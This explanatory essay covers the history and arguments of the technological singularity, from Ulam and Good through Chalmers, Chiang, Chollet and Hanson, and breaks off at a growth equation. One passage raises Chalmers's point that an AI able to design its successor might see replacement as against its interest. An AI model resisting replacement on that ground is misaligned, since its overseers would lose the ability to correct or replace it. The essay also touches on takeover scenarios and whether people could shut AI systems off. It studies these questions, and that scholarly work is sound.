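# The Singularity: runaway machine intelligence or a change in human knowledge?

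## What "the Singularity" has been taken to mean

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical transition after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Most people who use the word mean a transition caused by a computer system designing a better one, which is then better at designing the next, and so on until machines far exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject call this repeated redesign "recursive self-improvement". They call the rapid rise in intelligence that should follow an "intelligence explosion", and the resulting system a "superintelligence". The conventional picture is that the Singularity is such an explosion.

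The word has other uses. Some writers mean technological change that keeps getting faster, whatever drives it. Some mean a date past which nobody can forecast, and a few mean the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. The independent scholar William Benzon uses it for changes in how people think, like those that followed writing and calculation. People who disagree about whether the Singularity will come, or has already come, often mean different things by the word.

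### Ulam's two remarks

The history of the Singularity usually starts with a long memorial essay that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who did founding work in game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) places two remarks about the future side by side in his description of von Neumann's manner and conversation.

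Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly on aesthetic grounds, and he once told Ulam he feared that civilization might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him as saying that human interests may change and "the present curiosities in science may cease". In the next sentence, Ulam reports a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He writes that these make it look as though humanity is nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

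Ulam does not report von Neumann predicting that a singularity would end science. Later writers sometimes attribute that prediction to him by combining his remark about curiosity with the one about a singularity. The remark about curiosity is in von Neumann's own words and concerns taste. The remark about a singularity is Ulam's paraphrase of "one conversation", and Ulam does not say which speaker chose the word. Nothing in the text places the two remarks on the same occasion, and neither requires a self-improving machine. Von Neumann did begin a theory of automata late in life, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the essay, but the singularity remark refers to the acceleration of technology in general.

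To a mathematician "essential singularity" is also a technical phrase. The function 1/*z* misbehaves at zero in an orderly way: approach zero from any direction and the size of the function grows without limit. The function *e*^(1/*z*) has an essential singularity there, which is a good deal worse. However small a neighbourhood of zero one takes, the function comes as close as one likes to every number whatever, so that no trend leads up to the point at all. Whether Ulam or von Neumann meant that much is anybody's guess. A page later, though, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they already know it. A singularity is a point that this procedure cannot cross. (Ulam adds that most of the forecasts before the Second World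 War came out right, and that the calamity von Neumann expected soon after it did not arrive.)

### How the word came to mean intelligent machines

The idea of runaway machine intelligence came from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and argued that such a machine could design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. His passage on the intelligence explosion does not contain the word "singularity".

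Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word to machine intelligence in a paper for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge (1993) quotes both Ulam's sentence and Good's passage and acknowledges the difference between them. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann was thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would only get a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. The Singularity in this sense is the point where we must discard our old models because technology has produced minds greater than ours. Vinge expected the means to create such minds within thirty years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

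Vinge's version is narrower than Ulam's but wider than the conventional picture. He lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: researchers might build a superhuman computer; a large network together with its users might "wake up"; links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first is plainly an AI project, and Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier. In his account, feedback begins once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, because that progress should include making even more intelligent entities, on a shorter time scale.

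Vinge describes the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. He first says it is superhumanity, but later writes of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A single superhuman mind that never managed to build a better one would fit the first description but not the second. Vinge presumably thought that superhumanity would lead to a runaway, but that is a claim about the world, so it needs an argument and can't be established by definition.

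The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much larger public. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects engineers to work out how the human brain operates and to run its methods on vastly more powerful hardware. The resulting intelligence could then improve its own hardware and software in a rapidly accelerating cycle of recursive self-improvement. In Kurzweil's account, this cycle comes late in a much longer process of acceleration, in which each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, produces methods that speed up the next. Kurzweil thus kept the self-improving machine but restored the general acceleration of technology that Vinge had set aside as inessential, so the term's meaning did not simply narrow from Ulam to Good to Vinge to Kurzweil.

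### Nine senses, and Bostrom's three

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "the Singularity" in the literature and noted that many writers, including Vinge, combine several of them.

| Sense | What would happen | Proponents whom Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
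| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces intelligence greater than human | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People today cannot foresee what follows | Vernor Vinge |
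| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

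Most discussion of the Singularity concerns three ideas, a grouping that Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing in 1998. The first is change so fast that the curve of progress looks almost vertical, the second is superintelligence, and the third is a limit to prediction. Vinge seems to have believed in all three. They can be separated, though a reader of his 1993 essay can easily take them for a single idea.

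Fast change does not require superintelligence. Suppose cheap molecular manufacturing rebuilt the world economy in ten years, but no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. That would be Vinge's glut of technical riches, and Ulam's sentence would describe it too.

Superintelligence, for its part, does not need fast change. Sandberg shows this with a very simple model, which he takes from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Let human intelligence stay at a constant level *X*, and let machine intelligence grow along a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, where *a* is the starting level and *b* the gain per year. The machine draws level when *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*. If humans stand at 100 on some scale, and the machine starts at 10 and gains 3 a year, it passes them in year 30, and year 30 brings exactly as much progress as year 5 did. It may well feel sudden all the same.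 We notice small differences between minds near our own level and hardly notice them far below it, so a machine that climbs steadily can appear to stand still for decades and then to leap. (The model assumes, of course, that one can place people and machines on one scale, which some critics deny.)

The limit to prediction is also a separate idea. A general nuclear war would make most forecasts about the following century worthless, even without superintelligent machines. Conversely, someone who knew that a superintelligence was coming might still foresee some of what it would do, for instance by knowing what goals its makers had given it. In *Re: Black Goo*, a post to a mailing list, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for the burst of accelerating change, whether or not anyone can predict the outcome, and calling the limit to prediction "the horizon". He hoped the plainer name would make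 it less tempting to conclude that we can know nothing and may as well stop thinking.

### The two metaphors

Bostrom's suggestion is good partly because the word "singularity" calls to mind two concepts, one from mathematics and one from physics, and both have misled people.

In mathematics, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains it, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Take 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* some fixed date in the future. One year before *T* the value is 1; a hundredth of a year before, it is 100; at *T* itself there is no value. If one reads the curve as a history of technology, it seems to promise infinite progress on a particular day. Some critics have taken the promise literally and dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible, which Sandberg calls an unfortunate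 assumption, since hardly anybody holds the view they are dismissing. Kurzweil, for one, does not. Kurzweil writes that the Singularity reaches vast but finite levels of computation, and puts the capacity of the entire universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. (He does allow, as speculation, that an intelligence able to colonise other universes might eventually exceed any given limit.)

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, takes a weaker meaning from the mathematics, defining a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The graph of the absolute value of *t*, for example, falls to zero along a straight line, turns a sharp corner and rises again. Nothing on it is infinite, but the slope is undefined at the corner, and anyone who extended the left-hand line past zero would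 be wrong about everything to the right. This meaning is much closer to Vinge's use of the word for a point at which old models fail.

The term is an analogy with black holes. In theory, a black hole has a point of infinite density at its centre, which physicists call the singularity. The event horizon is the boundary around it from inside which no light escapes. People who say that we cannot see past the Singularity are comparing it to the event horizon rather than to the central point. Kurzweil more or less admits this when he moves from the central point to the event horizon and asks how brains limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second could imagine the thoughts of a civilization with 10^60. But he also points out that physicists have learned a fair amount about black holes without entering one, and he claims the same for the Singularity. He therefore treats the limit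 to prediction as a matter of degree, as anyone who describes the world after the Singularity must.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects their statements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had been saying so since January, repeated the claim and gave the reason that "AI is already superhuman at many things." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said more cautiously that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

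Whether Altman is right depends almost entirely on the definition. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is easy to meet because it requires only that AI systems have started to speed up AI research, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, was already reporting that its Claude models helped to build their successors. According to the same article, full recursive self-improvement had not arrived, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. On Good's definition, under which the machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, Altman's sentence looks false for that summer, because people were still doing at least some intellectual work that no machine could take over. Altman has also described the transition as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping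 point, which suggests that his own definition requires very fast change and perhaps nothing more.

Musk's conclusion does not follow from his reason. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody thought they had ended the human era. The Singularity in Good's sense requires machines that are superhuman at all things, not just many. A claim about fast change needs evidence about speed, which a list of accomplishments does not provide. Musk could make a better and more specific argument that the many things now include the ones that matter, such as programming and research.

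Hassabis claims less about the present but more about the future than his modest tone suggests, because the word "foothills" implies that there are mountains ahead. His remark fits all three of Bostrom's meanings equally well, and in each case it predicts further progress. Anyone who expects progress to level off should reject it as firmly as Altman's.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected outright the claims that the Singularity had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that none of the executives has defined the term, then considers several definitions. He argues that technology has not escaped human control, because people could still shut the systems off and mostly decline to out of greed. Humans have clearly not merged with AI through brain implants, which is how Kurzweil once described the Singularity in an interview, and Marcus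 thinks the future has not become impossible to foresee. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which an AI as good as the best humans should manage. By his count, the systems of the time could do no more than two.

The replies vary in strength. The reply to Good is the strongest because it names tasks that anyone can check, but new models could therefore make it out of date, and its count holds only for mid-2026. The reply about control is weaker. If firms and governments could stop but predictably will not, whether the technology is beyond human control depends on whether "control" means being able to stop it or being willing to. Marcus also points to employers who announced job cuts because of AI and later rehired, which is evidence about AI's economic effects so far but has little bearing on the sense Good had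 in mind. He leaves open that superintelligence may come some day but denies that it has arrived or is likely to arrive within the decade, and he finds Hassabis's word "foothills" safer.

### Three different charges

Marcus complains both that "the Singularity" has no definition and that it has not happened. He cannot make both complaints about the same claim, because to deny that we have reached the Singularity he has to supply definitions, and he does. Critics of the Singularity often shift between complaints in this way. It helps to distinguish three: that the idea is incoherent, that it is ill-defined, and that it is unsupported.

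An incoherent idea contradicts itself, so no evidence could rescue it. The mathematical metaphor, read literally, can seem incoherent because it seems to put an infinite quantity into a finite world. The limit to prediction can seem incoherent too, since it is odd to say that nothing after a certain date is foreseeable and then warn urgently about what will follow. On prediction, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reasonably replies that we can expect beings far more intelligent than us to have ideas we cannot now conceive, and so expect profound change, without being able to say what those ideas will be. This reply works if the future is only partly unpredictable, but it does not save the claim that literally nothing can be known. A critic might also argue that the conventional picture is incoherent for a deeper reason, such as that a machine cannot reason its way to concepts it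 lacks, but that would need its own argument.

Critics who call the Singularity ill-defined mean that the term has no settled meaning, so nobody could tell whether the Singularity had occurred. Sandberg mentions some who want to drop the term for this reason, and *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists many definitions that support their complaint. If some of these meanings are clear, a writer can pick one and keep to it. The objection is more serious when the chosen meaning is itself unclear. For example, if "intelligence" in "intelligence explosion" doesn't refer to anything measurable, choosing that sense over the other eight does not solve the problem.

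An unsupported claim is clear and consistent but lacks good evidence. A critic who calls the Singularity unsupported has to grant its definition, and the two sides can then argue about facts. Vinge made this easier than most by naming dates and describing what failure would look like. Vinge wrote that hardware performance might level off early in the new century because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement, and there would then be powerful machines but no runaway. Good had named a date too, and the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. That counts against Good's forecast, but it does not show that the idea of such a machine contradicts itself.

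## The argument from self-improving machines to an intelligence explosion

Good's missed date leaves his argument standing, and the argument is what later writers took from him. Its key step, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", from which Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. (As Vinge quotes the passage, Good went on to call the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. That proviso concerns whether people would come out of the explosion well, and the argument for the explosion doesn't depend on it.)

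Good (1962) had tried a cruder version of his 1965 argument. He supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Much of the gain in this version comes from spending more on hardware, whereas in the 1965 version it comes from the machine's skill as a designer.

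### Good's argument, step by step

Written out with the steps that Good left unstated, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
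6. The same goes for the new machine, and for each one after it.
7. Machines that can design better machines do so.
8. So there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the step about human designers and the assumption that each machine does what it is capable of. The argument has two weak points, though these additions make it look close to a proof.

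Good's ultraintelligent machine outdoes any one person, but it takes thousands of people, working over decades with the help of other computers, to build an advanced computer. A machine might design better than the cleverest engineer alive and still design worse than the industry that produced it, in which case it could not improve on itself. The natural solution is to run many copies of the machine. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers would do, and a population can fairly be compared with an industry. But this solution adds an assumption that Good never mentions, which is that the copies are cheap and work well together.

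The argument's other weakness is the step to later machines. Good's definition compares a machine with people. The second machine in the series also outdoes people, so it too can design better than they can. But the first machine designed the second, and the definition does not establish whether the second can design better than the first did, and so whether there will be a third. Establishing that requires a general rule relating a system's intelligence to how well it designs intelligent systems.

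### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers states the rule. He writes "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he suggests should exceed the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument is then short:

1. There will be AI, before long.
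2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers has to define the term this narrowly because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be trivially true.

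Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so we should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether such a system would understand or feel anything. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but the premise has become much easier to accept since then.

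The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that can easily be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but people don't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a perfect emulation of an average brain would still be an average mind. Machine learning seems extendible, because people who have trained one system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

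The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to this argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. One of his six arguments is that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Walsh asked why we should expect to improve the learning algorithm soon after reaching human level, when progress on such algorithms had been neither quick nor easy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* and reached a similar view, that a singularity may happen but is not certain, though he considered it more likely than Walsh did. Progress since then has fit Walsh's description poorly, but this does not fully settle the question, because learning methods might improve quickly up to human performance, while there are human examples to learn from, and then slow down. That did not happen in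 the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by learning from recorded human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and taught itself to play far better than any person in three days. However, a Go program can learn from whether it won or lost each game, and most intellectual work has no such clear result.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. For that step, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in how well a system can design other intelligent systems.

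Good's claim that each machine will design a better one is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion, because the gains might shrink. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, there is an explosion, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as whoever began the series. But Chalmers, considering how the thesis might fail, supposes that a 10 percent gain makes possible a further gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. That series can continue forever without getting even 22 percent above its starting point, although every machine still designs a better one.

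Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that we can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He could also replace "intelligence" with a narrower capacity, such as programming skill, provided that more of it brings proportionately more ability to create systems that have it, and that abilities we care about rise along with it. Whether they would is an open question. A machine might keep getting better at programming other machines without ever becoming much good at medicine.

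Chalmers gives little positive argument for the proportionality thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had training and a problem to work on that the average person lacks. Even if small differences in ability matter this much among humans, that is little evidence that they matter as much above the human range. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he thinks it likelier that one would fail to happen because people or the machines lacked the motivation to pursue it. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Others have since done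 so, including the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

### What "programming itself" could mean

A machine that "programs itself" could be doing any of at least three things, and the argument requires different premises for each.

The oldest proposed form of self-improvement is a system editing its own code. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts, includes an example from Yudkowsky. Somebody asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI finds one and installs it in itself. For this to lead to an explosion, the system must understand its own workings well enough to find changes that make it better at finding changes, and there must be enough such changes available without new hardware. Current systems don't fit this description well. The code that runs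 a large language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training. A model can rewrite the code to make itself run faster, but to make itself more intelligent by editing, it would have to understand those numbers, which nobody understands well.

A system might instead train a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI systems that "help train their successors", which they already did when he wrote. Chalmers's argument best fits self-improvement through successors, since it concerns a chain of separate systems, each of which builds the next. The argument depends on the extendible method and the proportionality thesis, and every system in the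 chain needs chips, electricity and training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that the data may run short first. Chalmers also notes that a system intelligent enough to design its replacement may be intelligent enough to see that a replacement is not in its interest, a problem that hardly arises when a system edits itself.

Finally, AI systems might take over a whole research organisation, with many copies writing the code, running the experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Large numbers of competent machines might be enough, even if none outdid the best human researchers at the start, so the organisation could begin work before any AI+ existed. But machines would have to take over every kind of work the organisation can't do without, because otherwise the work left to people would set the pace. In one of Anthropic's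 experiments, Claude agents designed every test in an open-ended safety project, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The company expects code review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if its models never acquired good judgement about which problems matter, because each researcher would steer far more work than before. That may well be right about speed, but while people still choose the direction, the machines are not designing their successors on their own. Whether they eventually do so depends on whether models can acquire that judgement. Anthropic suspects they will, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked, but more data and computing power may not produce it.

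### Faster thought and better thought

A system can improve by thinking the same thoughts faster or by thinking thoughts it could not have had before. Chalmers calls runaway improvement of the first kind a speed explosion and of the second kind an intelligence explosion.

The argument for a speed explosion is neater. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time in years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 4, so the speed would pass every finite level within four years. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and later marked the article obsolete. Physical limits would stop the process at some point,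 and anything in the design cycle that does not speed up with the designers might stop it much earlier.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky estimates how much waiting for computers would limit faster thinkers. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of fifty. That is generous. If the researchers went on working as they do now, a fiftyfold gain would require everything other than human thought to take up only about 2 percent of a project's time. A laboratory that spends a tenth of its time waiting for training runs cannot go even ten times faster, however fast its researchers think. Yudkowsky answers that such researchers would change their habits and choose smaller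 experiments, which is plausible for some questions but not for others.

Speed alone does not make thought better. Vinge illustrated this in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Walsh also uses a fast-thinking dog. The example has limits, because the minds in question are those of AI researchers, and a competent researcher with a thousand years to work would probably come up with something. But then the research makes the later minds better, and the question is again how much improvement a given amount of research would produce. Chalmers claims only that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion, which seems safe to say.

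### Chiang's compiler and the person with an IQ of 300

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticised the conventional picture in a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. His best example is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. An optimising compiler also makes the finished program run fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code.

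Suppose a programmer writes an optimising compiler and compiles it with an old compiler that does not optimise. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old one translated it badly. The programmer then uses the new compiler to compile its own source code, which yields a compiler that produces fast programs and also runs fast. This is self-improvement by any ordinary standard, but repeating the step any number of times only produces the same compiler again.

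A compiler that compiles itself gains speed only once, and it gets no better at speeding up other programs. Compiling preserves what a program does, so the methods in the compiler's source code carry over unchanged. To get a better compiler, somebody has to think of a new method, because the compiler can't.

Yudkowsky raised the same puzzle in 2008, when he wrote that any account of self-improving AI should explain why an optimising compiler can't be made faster and faster by running it repeatedly on its own source code. He distinguishes between the part of a system that does the improving and the part that is improved. The compiler's methods do the improving but are never improved themselves. He expects a system that works on itself to get almost nowhere below some threshold and to take off above it. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases on average 0.9994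 further neutrons, a single neutron leads to fewer than 1,700 altogether and the reaction dies. At 1.0006, the reaction grows until something stops it. Chiang's compiler is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a program must improve without limit merely because it can operate on itself. It doesn't show whether a system that can invent new methods would be above or below the threshold.

Chiang's other case concerns such a threshold. He observes that very clever people have not found a way to raise somebody's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than raising a higher one. Perhaps only a person with an IQ of 300 could raise anybody's intelligence, and even that person might only be able to raise others to 200. That would be a magnificent achievement, but the process would stop there because nobody new would reach 300. Software changes the case a little, since whoever has one program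 at 300 can copy it, but the copies would be no more intelligent than the original.

Chalmers calls this situation failure of takeoff: higher intelligence is possible, but those who have reached a certain level cannot create it. He can reply that we routinely create and improve software, whereas nobody can open up a person's brain and rewrite it, so the comparison with education makes the task look harder than it may be for machines. But nobody has shown that the machine at 300 can make one at 301, and Good assumes that it can when he writes "unquestionably". The possibility that it cannot is enough for Chiang to show a gap in the argument, but to claim that there will be no explosion, as his title does, he would need a reason to think that takeoff will actually fail.

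Chiang argues that human beings have collectively improved their own ability to think through writing, mathematics and tools. In *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, De Vries rejects his overall conclusion but mostly agrees with him that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilization as a whole, not in individuals.

### Chollet and the mind's surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had made a similar argument four years earlier in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence is always tied to a situation, which includes a body, an upbringing, a set of tools and a culture. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had few words, no books and hardly anything difficult to learn. Chollet says a better brain would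 still be limited by its surroundings, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output. In his view, it took a civilization to build AI, and no individual, human or AI, could do it alone.

The last step is aimed at the first weak point in Good's argument. Yudkowsky replies that single machines have already outdone the joint efforts of civilization at particular tasks. People had studied Go for a very long time, with masters, schools and libraries of games, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had teamed up against him online, led by four chess masters, which suggests that human brains do not combine very efficiently. Chollet also observes that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. MIRI replies that all humans have nearly the same brain. The smartest chimpanzee does not build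 rockets either, and it would be wrong to infer from this that nobody can walk on the Moon.

The two sides are closer on the role of surroundings than they sound. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but he denies that it needs a great deal, or that a machine needs as many years as a child does. Chalmers's definitions leave room for surroundings, since he counts a brain together with sufficiently sophisticated technology as a possible AI+. If Chollet is right that better tools make better minds, then improving tools is another way to reach greater intelligence. The two sides still disagree about how much contact with the world AI research takes. It takes more than Go, which needs none because the rules define the whole game, but less than farming or medicine, because much of it consists of running programs and seeing what they do.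 This fits rather well with Anthropic's account of its own models, in which Claude matched or beat skilled people at well-specified experiments but was much weaker at choosing what to aim for.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, an essay on his website, Chollet (2012) also makes an argument that does not mention surroundings. He models a scientific field as a pool of a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and pick whichever remaining discoveries give the most impact. Averaged over a hundred runs, the first researcher scores 801, the second 310 and the third 246. He concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder, and shows that an AI studying AI under such conditions would slow to a halt even if every discovery made it faster.

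Chollet's own figures do not look exponential, because an exponential decline loses the same proportion each time and these scores fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. More importantly, the halt follows from the assumption that there are only finitely many discoveries to make about intelligence. An AI that makes them all must stop improving, but the model does not establish whether it stops just above human level or very far above it. Chollet allows that progress might look exponential near the start if the pool of big discoveries is large, and that early progress could be enough to produce a superintelligence.

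### Hanson and the single project

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts more of the conventional picture than either Chiang or Chollet. He expects machines eventually to do nearly every mental task better than people, and he grants that this may greatly speed up economic growth. But in a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he rejects what he calls a local explosion. In this scenario, one project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and some weeks later the machine is powerful enough to take over the world.

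Hanson asks how the project could get so far ahead. To improve quickly across the board, it would have to innovate better than everyone else put together, and they are trying hard too. If better software helps to write better software, it also helps the project's rivals, at least once they can buy it. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop rivals from copying them, but the project would lose the income from selling them. Hanson also thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so no single brilliant idea would improve them all. He compares expecting such an idea to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry.

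Hanson also tested the argument against a historical case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world this way, it was Engelbart's. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

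Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop improved people's tools but not their brains, which he thinks matter far more. He thinks we overlook this because everyone we work with has a human brain. It is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet chimpanzees with the best tools would not do science. Evolution got from their level of intelligence to ours without any sign that each step was harder than the last. An AI that could redesign its equivalent of a brain could therefore improve what Engelbart's loop left unchanged.

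This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, but it is weaker support for the claim that one project would outrun all the others. Even if redesigning minds is enormously productive, several projects may learn to do it at about the same time, and evolution's record is not evidence of how fast a discovery spreads between competing firms. Yudkowsky has argued that it matters little whether the result is one agent or a hundred, so long as it behaves from outside like a single thing with coherent goals, but rival companies do not usually behave like that.

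By the end of 2026, neither man's expectations had proved entirely correct. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. He also did not expect general training methods to improve a wide range of skills together, as they have. But no small team has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. Several very large companies have advanced at roughly the same pace, and Anthropic describes most of its progress as repeatedly scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

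Chalmers's conclusion can be true even if Hanson is right about all of this. In his premises, Chalmers claims that superintelligence will come within decades of machines that surpass us, without specifying who will build it. Thousands of firms could each contribute, buying and copying one another's improvements as they do now.

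## Exponential growth, infinite growth and what has been measured

Chalmers's conclusion includes a time limit, so it depends on how fast the machines in his chain improve. An exponential curve never becomes vertical, but people often call such improvement exponential when they mean only that it is very fast, and then picture the near-vertical line that the word "singularity" suggests.

A quantity that grows by 10 percent a year doubles about every seven years, even after it has become a million times larger. Its value is finite on any given date. The point where its graph seems to bend sharply upward depends on where the graph ends. If the graph is extended by another century and rescaled to fit the page, the part that looked steep will look flat.

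Exponential growth need not be fast either. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent a year. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. His post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, is the first in a series from early 2018 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Thorstad does the same arithmetic for intelligence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with 20 years if it doubled every two years.

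### The growth equation

One equation covers slow, exponential and explosive growth:

*dI/dt* = *kI*^*p*

Here *I* is the level of machine intelligence, assuming a single number can measure it, and *dI/dt* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the pace. The growth exponent *p* expresses how strongly present intelligence speeds up further growth.

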